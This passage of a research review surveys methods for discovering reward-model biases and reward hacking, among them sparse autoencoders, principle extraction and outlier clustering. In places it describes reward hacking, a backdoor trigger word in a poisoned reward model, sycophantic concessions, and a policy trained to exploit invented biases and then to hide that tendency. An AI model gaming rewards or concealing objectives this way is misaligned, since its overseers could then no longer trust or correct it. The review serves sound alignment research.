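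|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45 |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual roleplay or descriptions | −14 | 9 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13 |
| Helpful–Harmless | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23 |
| Helpful–Harmless | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9 |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20 |
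| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 | 18 |

The 31-point penalty for refusals in LMArena is a safety problem. In the pairs with the largest values, one answer correctly refuses a toxic request, and people overwhelmingly chose the other, which often complies. Annotators of Anthropic's data preferred refusals. Developers often mix such datasets, which gives the reward model contradictory examples.

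The penalty for sustainability is harder to explain. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that the answers brought up sustainability where it had little to do with the prompt, so annotators were probably penalising irrelevance. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely cause, because about 75% of Community Alignment's annotators describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these preferences could still learn to penalise the topic itself, even when a user asks about it, and few people would suspect that bias in advance.

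Two checks suggest that the features reflect real preferences. Some Community Alignment annotators explained why they chose an answer, and WIMHF never used these explanations. A language model judged that, in 5,000 pairs, 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the four active features. The rate was 33.3% for four random inactive features, so about half of the matches could be coincidence. Three outside machine-learning researchers also rated 47 of the most predictive features and found all of them interpretable and 41 helpful for understanding what people prefer.

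The features also predict choices fairly well. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on each dataset, and on average the SAE features achieved 67% of that model's improvement over guessing, measured by AUC. The share was 93% on LMArena but only 30% on Anthropic's Helpful–Harmless data. WIMHF's features therefore miss most of what the reward model learned from that data, and would miss any biases in that part.

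### Following a pattern into the reward model

Movva and colleagues showed that the refusal pattern in the data also affected a trained model. A reward model trained on LMArena scored 8.9% on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25%, which shows that it had learned to favour unsafe answers. The researchers then swapped the winner and loser in the 1,000 pairs with the largest values on the refusal feature and trained again. Safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, and accuracy on the other questions stayed within the margin of error.

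This is good evidence that the reward model learned something harmful from those pairs, but it doesn't show exactly what. The model may have been rewarding toxic content, penalising refusals, or both, and swapping the labels changes what it learns about each. Scoring polite refusals of harmless requests would help to separate these possibilities.

### Asking a language model for principles

WIMHF's main predecessor, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (ICAI; Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024), relies on a language model to propose the patterns. In constitutional AI, a training method, developers write a list of principles and an AI model judges answers by them. ICAI works in reverse, starting with the judgements and looking for a short list of principles from which a language model could reconstruct them.

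ICAI first gives a language model one comparison at a time and has it suggest principles that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It clusters similar suggestions and keeps one at random from each cluster. The language model then judges which answer in every pair each remaining principle favours, or whether the principle is irrelevant. A principle that matches the annotators' choices on 300 pairs, contradicts them on 200 and is irrelevant to 500 scores 300 − 200 = 100. ICAI discards principles that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs and returns those with the highest scores. Without this testing, the principles reconstructed the annotators' choices less well on every dataset.

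To look for biases, Findeis and colleagues generated 400 candidate principles from 1,000 pairs of answers, hand-picked the suspicious ones and tested them on about 13,000 pairs. The wordier answer won 57% of the time in Chatbot Arena (LMArena's earlier name) and 58% in PRISM. Answers with numbered lists won 62% of the time in Chatbot Arena and 72% in PRISM. Answers that put neutrality ahead of information won 58% of the time in PRISM but only 41% in Chatbot Arena. Most of these biases were already known, but the neutrality result shows again how much they depend on the dataset.

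Movva and colleagues compared WIMHF with ICAI, taking the ten strongest features from each method for each of five datasets. With length held constant, 43 of WIMHF's 50 features predicted people's choices, against 28 of ICAI's. When all the features were included in one regression, the counts were 34 and 21. ICAI missed the unsafe preferences in LMArena and the penalty for sustainability. It tended to return general principles, such as answering the question with specifics, probably because a language model asked to explain a single choice will give a sensible reason. ICAI did better on PKU-SafeRLHF, where eight of its features predicted choices in the joint regression, compared with four of WIMHF's.

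### Patterns written as code

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) gives GPT-4o small batches of examples without their labels and asks it to propose patterns. Each pattern is written as a line of code that returns true or false, such as a check for more than 300 words. Running the code on the whole dataset takes almost no compute and always gives the same result. A pattern is kept only if it predicts the label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part.

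UNMASK was built for text classifiers but was also run on RewardBench 2. The odds ratio in the table is the odds of the stated outcome when the pattern is present, divided by the odds when the pattern is absent.

| Part of RewardBench 2 | Pattern in the answer | Associated with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.1 |
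| Focus | "In summary," | Rejected | 4.9 |
| Safety | Apologetic words | Chosen | 25.5 |
| Mathematics | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Markdown headers | Chosen | 2.8 |
| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.0 |

In the sixth part, which tests precise instruction following, none of 95 candidate patterns passed.

Ravuru and Srivastava overstate their result when they say that UNMASK recovered known reward-model biases without being told to look for them. The prompt that asks GPT-4o for patterns gives text length, sentence count and punctuation as examples. More importantly, the run used no reward model. It used RewardBench 2, a test set whose labels show which answers its makers consider correct. Long answers in its Focus part tend to be the wrong ones, so a reward model with the classic bias towards length would lose points there.

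UNMASK found ways to score well on the benchmark without judging quality. A reward model that only penalized length would do well on Focus, and Fein and colleagues measured a bias against long answers in several recent models. The apologies in the Safety part are different, because refusing is often the correct answer and many refusals begin with an apology.

### Clusters in a reward model's own representation

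Researchers can also group the answers a policy writes during training by their similarity in the reward model's internal representation. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this with a reward model that compresses each answer into a short vector. The model's training penalises any information in that vector that doesn't help to predict people's preferences.

The researchers noticed that when a policy over-optimised, many of its answers landed far from those of the starting model. They group the policy's answers with a standard clustering algorithm and calculate a Cluster Separation Index:

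CSI = Σ |Cᵢ| · dᵢ

|Cᵢ| is the number of answers in cluster i, and dᵢ is the distance from the cluster's centre to the nearest answer from the starting model. If 90 answers form a cluster at distance 0.5 and 10 form another at distance 20, the index is 45 + 200 = 245. If both clusters were at distance 0.5, it would be 50. In one run against an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high.

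A follow-up by Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, drops the clusters and measures each answer separately:

D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

Here s is the answer's vector, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the starting model's vectors. This is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a shift relative to how much the starting model's answers vary in that direction. A shift of 0.5 counts as 5 if the standard deviation is 0.1, but as 0.5 if it is 1. The method flags an answer if fewer than 1% of the starting model's answers should lie that far out. The share of flagged answers indicates how serious the problem is. The pattern held for four language models on 15 datasets.

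Neither study used the outliers to discover a bias. To check that the outliers were bad answers, the researchers gave GPT-4 a list of known faults: excessive caution, straying from the request, and repetitive or padded text. They showed that answers with these faults tend to be outliers. GPT-4 would probably have labeled an answer as normal if its fault was not on the list. The outliers that GPT-4 did not label as faulty would therefore be the natural place to look for new exploits.

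The method also requires developers to train an InfoRM model and use it to inspect the policy's output, because outliers in an ordinary reward model did not reliably correspond to bad answers. If an exploit depends on a detail that InfoRM discards, the answer may not appear as an outlier.

Later work clusters other kinds of internal data. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) computes a "fingerprint" for each answer from the model's gradients and uses the fingerprints to split the answers into two groups. An expert who hasn't been told the loophole reads samples and decides which group contains the cheating answers. This is closer to an open search, but the method outputs only the probability that an answer belongs to the cheating group, so the expert would have to describe any exploit.

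*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) sorts a model's working into 64 clusters and 12 broader groups, which a language model names without seeing any labels. It named one group "equality bypass hacking", but the network that produced the clusters had been trained on labels for hacking and for the type of exploit. When the network was given only the general hacking labels, the corresponding group was called "evaluation hacking". The specific name appeared only after someone had labelled that kind of exploit. The clusters also don't come from a reward model's representation.

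None of these studies has used clustering to name a previously unknown reward-model bias. They flag suspicious answers, or the point in training when such answers appear, and there is little evidence that clustering could do more. A fairer test would combine clustering with WIMHF's naming step, by having a language model describe each outlying cluster and testing the description on other answers.

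Reading a policy's answers in training order has worked somewhat better. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, an AI agent samples answers from across a training run, picks out a suspicious pattern and narrows down when it began. The agent succeeded in three of the four cases described, where the patterns were mostly repeated words, templates or structures. In the fourth, it looked only at the first and last checkpoints, which can show that hacking happened but not when it began. The researchers had already observed hacking in all of these runs, and warn that subtler exploits may need a stronger outside judge.

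### From a pattern in the data to a bias in the model

A pattern that predicts people's choices may not be the reason for them. WIMHF holds only length constant, so an effect it attributes to one feature may come from another that occurs with it. For example, the effect it attributed to sustainability probably came from irrelevance. Findeis and colleagues point out that several different lists of principles may explain the same choices equally well. This matters less than it might seem because a reward model learns from the same correlations and, as Movva and colleagues note, can pick up a feature that doesn't cause people's choices.

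A particular model may not learn a pattern that is present in its training data, and UNMASK's experiments on classifiers give the clearest evidence of this. Ravuru and Srivastava trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They found ten surface patterns in the training data, such as a "not" in the second sentence, which often goes with a contradiction. GPT-4o then rewrote examples to remove each pattern without changing the correct label. BERT's predictions depended on nine of the patterns and RoBERTa's on only six, although both had trained on the same data. The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10, had no significant effect on either model, though that test had only 27 usable examples. For two sets of film reviews, none of the 13 patterns tested affected the classifier.

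Reward models can also have biases that don't show up in preference data. In ICAI's test, people chose the vaguer answer only about 26% of the time, so that data gives no reason to suspect a bias toward vagueness. Yet Bharadwaj and colleagues found this bias in reward models. The two studies used different data, but the biases that reward models inherit from pretraining support the same conclusion.

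The search can also find only differences that occur in the data. For example, no regression on the answers Wang and colleagues sampled could have found the bias towards triple spaces. These differences depend on how developers generate the answers. PRISM's answers come from 21 language models and differ in tone and willingness to engage, while Community Alignment's come from one model told to express diverse values and differ more in content.

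WIMHF's small number of features adds to this problem. On Community Alignment, an SAE with 32 features found 24 distinct ones, and one with 128 found 72. The researchers kept 32 because the larger SAE had more duplicates and didn't predict choices any better. That is reasonable for summarising a dataset, but a policy can learn to rely heavily on a rare feature that adds almost nothing to average accuracy.

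To study the reward model more directly, researchers could run WIMHF's regression twice on the same pairs, once to predict people's choices and once to predict which response the reward model scores higher. A feature with a much higher coefficient in the second regression would be a candidate for testing with counterfactual pairs. Researchers can also make a similar comparison for one suspicious word, as OpenAI did with "goblin", or train the SAE on the reward model's activations.

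### Are these patterns exploits?

The sustainability penalty is the finding most likely to be new. The refusal penalty is less surprising, since earlier work had shown that training on LMArena data makes models less safe; WIMHF identified which comparisons were responsible. Most of the other patterns concern length, formatting, directness or hedging. The specific stock phrase in RewardBench 2's mathematics questions is new, but it is a quirk of that test set.

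Nobody has used counterfactual pairs to show that any of these features by itself raises or lowers a reward model's score. The relabelling experiment comes closest, but it covers only refusals.

With this approach, it is hard to judge whether the preferred answers are worse, because the labels are people's own choices. A pattern in the data becomes a bias only if the reward model exaggerates it or applies it in the wrong place, or if the annotators' choices are wrong by some other standard. RewardBench 2's safety questions provide such a standard for refusals. There is none for the sustainability penalty, and the annotators may have been right about the prompts they saw.

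None of the WIMHF, ICAI or UNMASK experiments trained a policy, but the refusal penalty is large enough to roughly estimate its effect on one. A 31-point difference would result if refusals won about 34.5% of the time against answers that comply. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that learned this exactly would score refusals 0.64 points lower. If the starting policy refuses 10% of requests, the optimal policy would refuse about 3% with β at 0.5, and about one in 5,500 with β at 0.1. Refusing less is easier to learn than adding triple spaces, because the policy already complies with most requests and only has to stop refusing the rest.

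## Reading the reward model's internal activations

WIMHF trains its sparse autoencoder (SAE) on embeddings of the answers, so its features show how answers differ, whether or not any reward model responds to those differences. An SAE trained on a reward model's own activations shows what information the model has available when it computes a score. Researchers can also set one feature to zero while the reward model reads an answer and measure how much the score changes. This test is more direct than rewriting the answer, because the text stays the same and a rewriter can't introduce a second change.

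### Removing features one at a time

Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) made an early attempt at this in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*. They studied a 7-billion-parameter preference model (another name for a reward model) built on GPT-J, an old open language model, and trained on Anthropic's Helpful–Harmless data. They trained SAEs with about 32,000 features each on layers 2, 8, 12, 14, 16 and 20.

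Removing every feature in turn would take too long, so they first estimated the effects with attribution patching:

change in score when feature i is removed ≈ −fᵢ · (∇r · dᵢ)

Here fᵢ is how active the feature is, dᵢ is the direction it adds to the layer's activations, and ∇r is the gradient of the score with respect to those activations. The gradient is the same for every feature, so the estimate takes little compute. If a feature's activity is 2 and the score rises by 0.3 per unit along its direction, removing the feature should lower the score by 0.6.

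But the slope may change on the way to zero, so Riggs and Brinkmann averaged it over four steps. If the four slopes were 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the average would be 0.15 and the estimated drop only 0.3. They then removed each of the 300 features with the largest estimates and recorded the real change in score. This takes about a hundredth of the compute needed to remove all 32,000 one at a time.

They searched only the 2,000 pairs, out of about 155,000, where the reward model's scores for the chosen and rejected answers differed most. They acknowledge that this would miss many features that matter elsewhere in the data. The sample is especially poor for finding small biases, because a bias worth a fraction of a point matters most when the two answers' scores are otherwise close.

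After reading the texts that activated a feature, they wrote short prompts and answers to test their interpretation. Most were variations on "Paris is the capital of France".

| Pattern in the answer | Effect on the score | After removing the related features |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | Lower | In one answer from the data, the score rose from 4.79 to 6.02, but in the test prompts part of the penalty remained |
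| Repeating earlier text | Lower | Part of the penalty remained |
| URLs | Lower | Part of the penalty remained, even with the top five features removed |
| "Thank you. No problem!" | Higher | The bonus disappeared in only some of the versions tested |
| Conceding an error that the assistant had not made | Higher | Part of the bonus remained |

Some of these preferences are absurd. A made-up URL scored below an irrelevant fact about Paris, and adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised its score considerably. Telling the user "You're right" and retracting a correct answer also raised the score on three other questions, about Huckleberry Finn, the largest mammal and the number of planets. Many other features looked sensible, such as those for correct grammar and staying on topic.

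The unexplained remainder may arise partly because one behaviour can be spread over several features. For example, a second feature connected with repetition was active on the punctuation after the repeated text. Another possible cause is that SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly. The SAEs for later layers were worse by most measures and harder to interpret. Removing a single feature can therefore understate how much a pattern affects the reward model's score.

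A feature can also have a large effect on scores without being exploitable. Features for famous names and film titles changed the scores of answers in the data, but Riggs couldn't write prompts that exploited them. Riggs later suspected that these features belonged to a broader group of features for items in a list.

### Would reading the answers have worked as well?

A commenter on the post asked whether the SAE was necessary, since someone could read high-scoring answers, notice that they contain "thank you" more often, add the phrase to other answers and check the scores. The commenter believed AI companies already find biases such as length this way, and asked whether the new method did any better.

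Riggs replied that features help suggest hypotheses and isolate an effect. For example, someone who shortens an answer to test for length bias may also delete its final full stop, which the reward model rewards separately. The features would show both changes. Riggs was less hopeful about finding spurious features across a large dataset without a hypothesis, because the current method had missed some features that affect reward.

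Another commenter's word counts support the objection. In Anthropic's training data, "https://" appeared only in the rejected answer in 940 pairs and only in the chosen answer in 199, so the answer with the link lost about 83% of these comparisons. A simple search for strings that predict the label would have found this. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that learned this pattern exactly would score links about 1.55 points lower. With β at 0.5, the optimal policy would cut the odds of including a link by a factor of about 22. "I don't know" had a weaker association, with 230 pairs against 165.

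The phrase "Thank you. No problem!" is better evidence that the SAE is useful. Riggs believed, but had not checked, that the assistant never says both halves in the training data and only says something like "My pleasure" after the user has thanked it. If so, nobody could have noticed the phrase by reading scored answers, but it is also less dangerous because a policy would rarely write it.

Riggs thought GPT-J was a weak basis for a reward model and would have been surprised to find the same faults in ChatGPT's reward model. The preference for triple spaces in a much newer reward model suggests that better models still have silly preferences, though not necessarily the same ones.

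### Large contributions that explain little

Ranking features by how much each adds to the final score takes less compute. Most reward models compute the score as r = w · h + b, where h is the last layer's activation vector and w is a fixed list of weights. Each part of the network adds its output to a running total that becomes h, so the score splits exactly into contributions from the parts. In *reward-lens*, a software library for this kind of analysis, Nadaf (2026) tested whether the parts with the largest contributions are also the ones that matter most.

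To compare each part's contribution with its effect, Nadaf swapped one part's activations at a time between the preferred and rejected answers and measured the change in score. On a helpfulness question, the final feed-forward block of an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model contributed 5.60 points, more than any other part, but swapping it had almost no effect. Swapping the first feed-forward block changed the score by 30.31 points. Across 64 parts, the rank correlation between contribution and effect averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for a second reward model, ArmoRM. These averages are rough because each covers only three pairs of answers.

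Nadaf's explanation is that other parts of the network compensate when a late part changes. That can't fully explain the result for the final block, because only a normalisation step and the score come after it. The block may add about 5.60 points to both answers, in which case swapping would change nothing. On either explanation, a large contribution doesn't show why one answer scored higher than the other.

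The same caution applies to SAE features. The library can rank them by w · dᵢ without running the reward model, though Nadaf had not yet tried this. Attribution patching is safer because its gradient passes through the later layers. Riggs and Brinkmann also checked their shortlist by removing the features.

The names given to internal directions can also be misleading. Nadaf derived directions for six concepts chosen in advance and added each to the Skywork model's activations. All six raised the score, including confidence (0.77 points per unit) and hedging (0.71 points per unit). Two nearly opposite concepts should not have almost the same effect, so the directions probably share a more general quality.

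### Features sought under the heading of safety

Later studies have used better SAEs and newer reward models, but most of them decided beforehand what kind of feature to look for. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, looked for features related to safety. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety comparisons, then trained an SAE with 16,384 features on activations from three-quarters of the way through the network. Each feature received a contrast score:

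sᵢ = (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) / (hᵢ⁺ + hᵢ⁻ + C)

hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ are the feature's total activity on chosen and rejected answers, and C is the average total across all features, which keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. With totals of 300 and 100 and C at 100, the score is 200 / 500 = 0.4.

GPT-4o then rated the features with the strongest contrasts from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety. In a check on 500 random features, its ratings matched people's more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than two points. The researchers kept the 32 features rated 5, which they say removes spurious patterns that separate chosen from rejected answers but are unrelated to safety. Those patterns are the target when searching for unknown exploits, so the discarded features might be a better place to look than the 32 that were kept.

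To show that the 32 features matter, Shi and colleagues used them to rank the training pairs. When they reversed the labels of a small share of the pairs that most favoured safe answers and retrained the reward model, its accuracy on safety questions fell sharply, while its accuracy on ordinary chat barely changed. Discarding the lowest-ranked pairs improved safety accuracy. These results are good evidence that the features identify influential training examples, but they don't show that removing a feature from the trained model would change its scores.

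The top-ranked feature also shows how uncertain the labels are. GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. Its contrast score was +0.59, so by the formula it was more active in the answers annotators chose. Those answers may be refusals that name the harm, or the description may be wrong.

### A reward model built from features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built the SAE into the reward model. Their model, SARM, cuts a Llama 3 language model in half, passes the middle layer's activations through an SAE and computes the score as a weighted sum of the features:

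r = Σ zᵢ · wᵢ

zᵢ is a feature's activity and wᵢ its learned weight. The 8-billion-parameter version has 65,536 features, of which 192 are active at a time. Because no layers follow the SAE, setting a feature to zero lowers the score by exactly zᵢ · wᵢ. A feature's contribution and the effect of removing it are therefore the same, which avoids the problem that Nadaf found in ordinary reward models.

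SARM's SAE learns features from general web text, and GPT-4o names each feature from passages that activate it, without a preset list of topics. The published examples of features associated with human preferences include calculations and programming, and ethical considerations. For the main demonstration, the researchers chose to focus on safety and changed the weights of safety-related features to shift the scores.

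This design would make a search for exploits fairly easy. One could list the features with the largest positive weights, pick out those whose descriptions have nothing to do with quality, and test them with counterfactual pairs. But the results would apply only to SARM itself, so a developer who wants to audit an existing reward model would still need a separate SAE. SARM's lower layers also keep training after its SAE is frozen, so features may come to represent something different from what they did originally. Naming the features after training reduces this problem.

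### Three changes chosen in advance

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) used SAEs to detect inputs that reverse a reward model's ranking without changing which answer is better. The researchers chose three kinds of change beforehand. In the first, GPT-4o repeatedly paraphrased the words that the score was most sensitive to until the ranking flipped. The second added a warning to the better answer and "This response is helpful and safe for general users" to the worse one. The third put the trigger word "SUDO" in the prompt, for a reward model trained on deliberately poisoned data.

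The researchers trained a small classifier to tell altered pairs from originals, using the difference between the two answers' average SAE features at layer 12. They trained another on average raw activations. Accuracy on Anthropic's harmlessness data was as follows, where guessing would give about 50%:

| Reward model | Change | Raw activations (%) | SAE features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | Paraphrase | 50.9 | 94.6 |
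| Skywork-Llama-8B | Added phrases | 68.9 | 93.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-4B | Paraphrase | 56.1 | 94.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-4B | Added phrases | 77.5 | 94.9 |
| Beaver-7B | Paraphrase | 54.1 | 92.1 |
| Beaver-7B | Added phrases | 78.8 | 95.5 |
| Poisoned 7B model | Trigger word | 54.3 | 92.7 |

The gap is large, but some of it may come from the averaging. SAE features are computed from the raw activations, so they can't contain extra information about a single token, but their averages can preserve information that averaging the raw activations loses. If a raw value is +1 on one token and −1 on the next, it averages zero, while two SAE features that separately record the positive and negative values average 0.5 each. In the paraphrase result, the classifier may partly be detecting GPT-4o's wording, since GPT-4o rewrote the altered answers. Paraphrases that left the ranking unchanged would be a useful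 control.

Repairing the scores was harder than detecting the changes. One method learned a correction to the score from the SAE features. For Skywork-Llama-8B, it restored the correct ranking in 81.3% of the pairs with added phrases but only 20.5% of the paraphrased pairs. Another method suppressed the features that the change had activated most. It restored 95.1% of the rankings reversed by the trigger word, but suppressing the paraphrase features in Skywork-Qwen-4B reduced its accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 83.0% to 59.6%.

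Every classifier and repair needed examples of the change it targeted. The activation-based detector in Adversarial Reward Auditing also needs examples of what it is meant to catch. Encouragingly, the SAE classifiers kept their advantage on new variants of the three changes, but these were still known kinds of change. The researchers suggest watching the unstable features while a policy trains, which could reveal an exploit early if it activates those features.

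Studies that edit a reward model's internals to remove biases usually start from a list of biases as well. Shinoda and colleagues chose five style biases, including length and the number of paragraphs. *BiasReducer* automatically selects the attributes that matter for a new dataset, but only from a predefined set.

### When features track something obvious

Another approach, which needs no prior hypothesis, is to compare the features active in high-reward and low-reward answers. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) tried this on written-out reasoning from reinforcement learning runs in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*. They ran 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward texts through Llama-3.1-8B and trained an SAE on the activations. They used no reward model's activations, so they were studying how an ordinary language model represents the texts.

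The researchers measured separation with the silhouette score, which is near 1 when two groups form tight, distinct clusters and near 0 when they overlap. With all 16,384 features, the score was 0.005. It rose to 0.79 when they kept only the features that best separated the groups and mapped them into a few dimensions. Selecting features this way makes a high score likely, so they looked for simpler explanations.

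High-reward texts had a median length of 1,211 words, compared with 453 for low-reward texts. They put the final answer in a box 99% of the time, compared with 69%, and always closed the reasoning block, compared with 83%. A classifier using only these three features had an AUC of 0.70, and one using word frequencies reached 0.84. An existing SAE trained on ordinary text barely separated the two groups, with a silhouette score of 0.012.

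Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly track whether a solution is complete, rather than how good its reasoning is. Their evidence better supports a general difference in the text than a difference in completeness. When they removed the answer and structure cues from the word-frequency classifier, its AUC stayed at 0.83, so other differences in wording must have been enough to separate the groups. Someone looking for exploits should run a simple text classifier first, because a feature that only reproduces the classifier's result just labels a difference the classifier already found.

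### Translating activations into text

Labelling thousands of SAE features is slow and the labels are often unreliable. Newer methods train a language model to describe activations directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. One turns an activation vector z into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards them with

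−2 · (1 − cos(z, ẑ))

where ẑ is the rebuilt vector and the cosine measures how closely the two directions match. A perfect match scores 0, a cosine of 0.9 scores −0.2 and an opposite direction scores −4.

This reward depends only on whether the second model can identify the vector from the description, not on whether the description is true. Both models also first learn from summaries that Claude wrote of the text preceding each activation, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes. The descriptions may therefore contain more information about the text than about what the network does with it.

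In *Activation Oracles* (2025), a language model (the oracle) receives activations and a question about them. The input can also be the difference between two activation vectors, or the direction of a single SAE feature. In a test Anthropic described, an oracle recovered a secret word from a model trained to give hints about the word without saying it.

Nobody appears to have applied either method to a reward model, though it looks feasible. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an autoencoder trained for one model still works on lightly fine-tuned versions of it, with little loss of accuracy. Many reward models are fine-tuned versions of open language models, although reward training may change them more than light fine-tuning does. A researcher could give an oracle the difference between the activations for two answers and ask how the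 answers differ. The researcher would still need to test the reply on counterfactual pairs, because a difference that the reward model represents may not affect its score.

*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to turn a reward model into a written rubric. Like the explainer that He and colleagues trained, this method treats the reward model as a black box and doesn't read its activations.

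Other work reads the policy after training. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (Marks, Abdullah et al., 2023) trained SAEs on the five layers that RLHF had changed most and used the features to estimate what feedback the policy had learned to expect. GPT-4 picked out features related to the training task, so this search also began with an idea of what to look for. Such tools could also be tried on policies that exploit reward models on purpose, such as the one with a hidden objective released in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025).

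### Explaining a find and making one

Internal features are most useful when a researcher already has a puzzling score to explain. For example, Wang and colleagues found a bonus for mental health advice that may really be a penalty on curt refusals. Attribution patching on a refusal with and without the advice would list the features that account for the difference in score. The advice would be responsible if removing the features that represent it eliminated most of the bonus, and the curtness would be responsible if removing its features raised the score of the refusal without advice by a similar amount.

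There is much less evidence that studying internal features is enough by itself to find new exploits. Riggs and Brinkmann came closest, since nobody had told them to look for "Thank you. No problem!" and the phrase clearly adds nothing to an answer about Paris. But they tested the phrase only on short prompts and never trained a policy against the reward model. Rewarding false concessions is a form of sycophancy, which researchers had already documented.

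Wang and colleagues also tried to find undesirable SAE features that raise the reward, and report that their initial experiments were "not as fruitful" as their main method, though they still consider the approach viable. They give no numbers, so we can't tell whether the SAE lacked the right features, the labels were too vague, or the features had little effect on the score. A fairer comparison would answer the question Riggs's commenter asked in 2024. It would give the same proposer the same reward model and testing budget twice, once with only scored answers and once with a list of influential features as well.

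## Tests with planted biases: how much the methods miss

The search by Wang and colleagues found biases in 7 of its 20 topics. The reward model may have no biases in the other 13, or the search may have missed them, and the results don't show which. Recall, the share of a model's biases that a method finds, would answer this, but researchers can't calculate it without knowing how many biases there are. They can know this number if they plant the biases themselves. If they plant ten and the search finds six, recall is 60%.

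Most tests of this kind plant behaviour in a policy. For reward models, the main evidence is one small experiment.

### A bonus added to the scores

Wang and colleagues used one ordinary reward model as both the scorer and the judge. They planted three attributes, one at a time: opening with a word like "Sure" or "Certainly", using section headers, and using lists. A simple text-matching rule can detect each of them. When an answer had the planted attribute, they added a bonus b to the scorer's score and subtracted b from the judge's. If b were 0.5, an answer originally scored 2.0 would get 2.5 from the scorer and 1.5 from the judge. They also added random noise to both scores to stand in for the other attributes that affect a reward.

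The test covered only the first step of the search, in which a language model reads scored answers and proposes attributes. Each condition had ten trials, so the results are rough. Eight successes out of ten, for example, are compatible with a true success rate from 49% to 94%.

The proposer could still name the affirmative openings when the noise was much larger than the bonus, probably by guessing. Guessing works for familiar biases like these three but would help much less with triple spaces.

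The proposer's success depended heavily on how common the attribute was in the sampled answers. It did best when many answers had the attribute and many lacked it, and worse when nearly all or almost none had it. This makes sense because the proposer compares answers to the same prompt, so it needs a set that contains both kinds. The table shows how often a set would contain both, with eight answers per prompt and 50 prompts (both numbers are invented).

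| Share of answers with the attribute | Chance that a set of eight contains both kinds | Expected number of such sets out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 50 |
| 10% | 57% | 28 |
| 1% | 8% | 4 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.4 |
| 99% | 8% | 4 |

If an attribute occurs in one answer in a thousand, the proposer would probably never see an example. The search would need about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of including one. A single example is also weak evidence, because that answer will differ from the others in many other ways. Suppose rewards have a standard deviation of 3 points and the attribute is worth 1 point. Measuring that bonus to within about 0.3 points (one standard error) takes 100 examples, which means 100,000 answers. A reward model can score that many, but a language model can't usefully read them all, so another method would have to pick out the attribute first.

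A policy can still learn to exploit an attribute this rare, because training generates so many answers. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), Prime Intellect trained a 1-billion-parameter model to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded a single word. "Midnight" appeared in 1.56% of stories at the start and in half of them after 18 training steps. "Copper" started at 0.31% and took 45 steps to reach half. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and was at 47.7% and still rising after 100 steps.

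Those 100 steps produced 12,800 stories, of which about 20 would have contained "Tuesday" even at the starting rate. The starting rates for the rarest words are rough, though. All the published percentages match whole numbers of stories out of 640, which would mean the figure for "Tuesday" comes from one story. The prompt also set no other requirements, so the bonus had little competition. In a real reward model, stronger preferences could make the policy learn the bias more slowly or not at all.

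Wang and colleagues' full search can find some rare attributes by generating variations on earlier candidates. Of the 17 candidates in their final test, five, including triple spaces, never occurred in the sampled answers. But the recall test did not include the variation rounds, so it is unknown how much they help.

The researchers conclude that their pipeline "likely hasn't missed any obvious and pervasive biases". The test supports this for common, familiar attributes, but it makes the search easier in two ways. The planted bonus was the same for every prompt, while the real effect of triple spaces was positive on some topics and negative on others. The judge was also certain to disfavor whatever the scorer favored, so the test can't measure how many biases the search misses because a real judge has the same ones.

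### A policy trained on 52 invented biases

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes a much larger test with human investigators. They audited a policy, not a reward model, and the 52 reward model biases the policy had learned about were fictional.

The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic documents about a made-up Oxford study. The documents described 52 biases in reward models, such as favouring recipes with chocolate, favouring Python code with camelCase variable names, and penalising advice to see a doctor. The researchers then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of these biases. It also began to exploit the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general tendency to do whatever it believed reward models like. They then trained it not to admit to this tendency.

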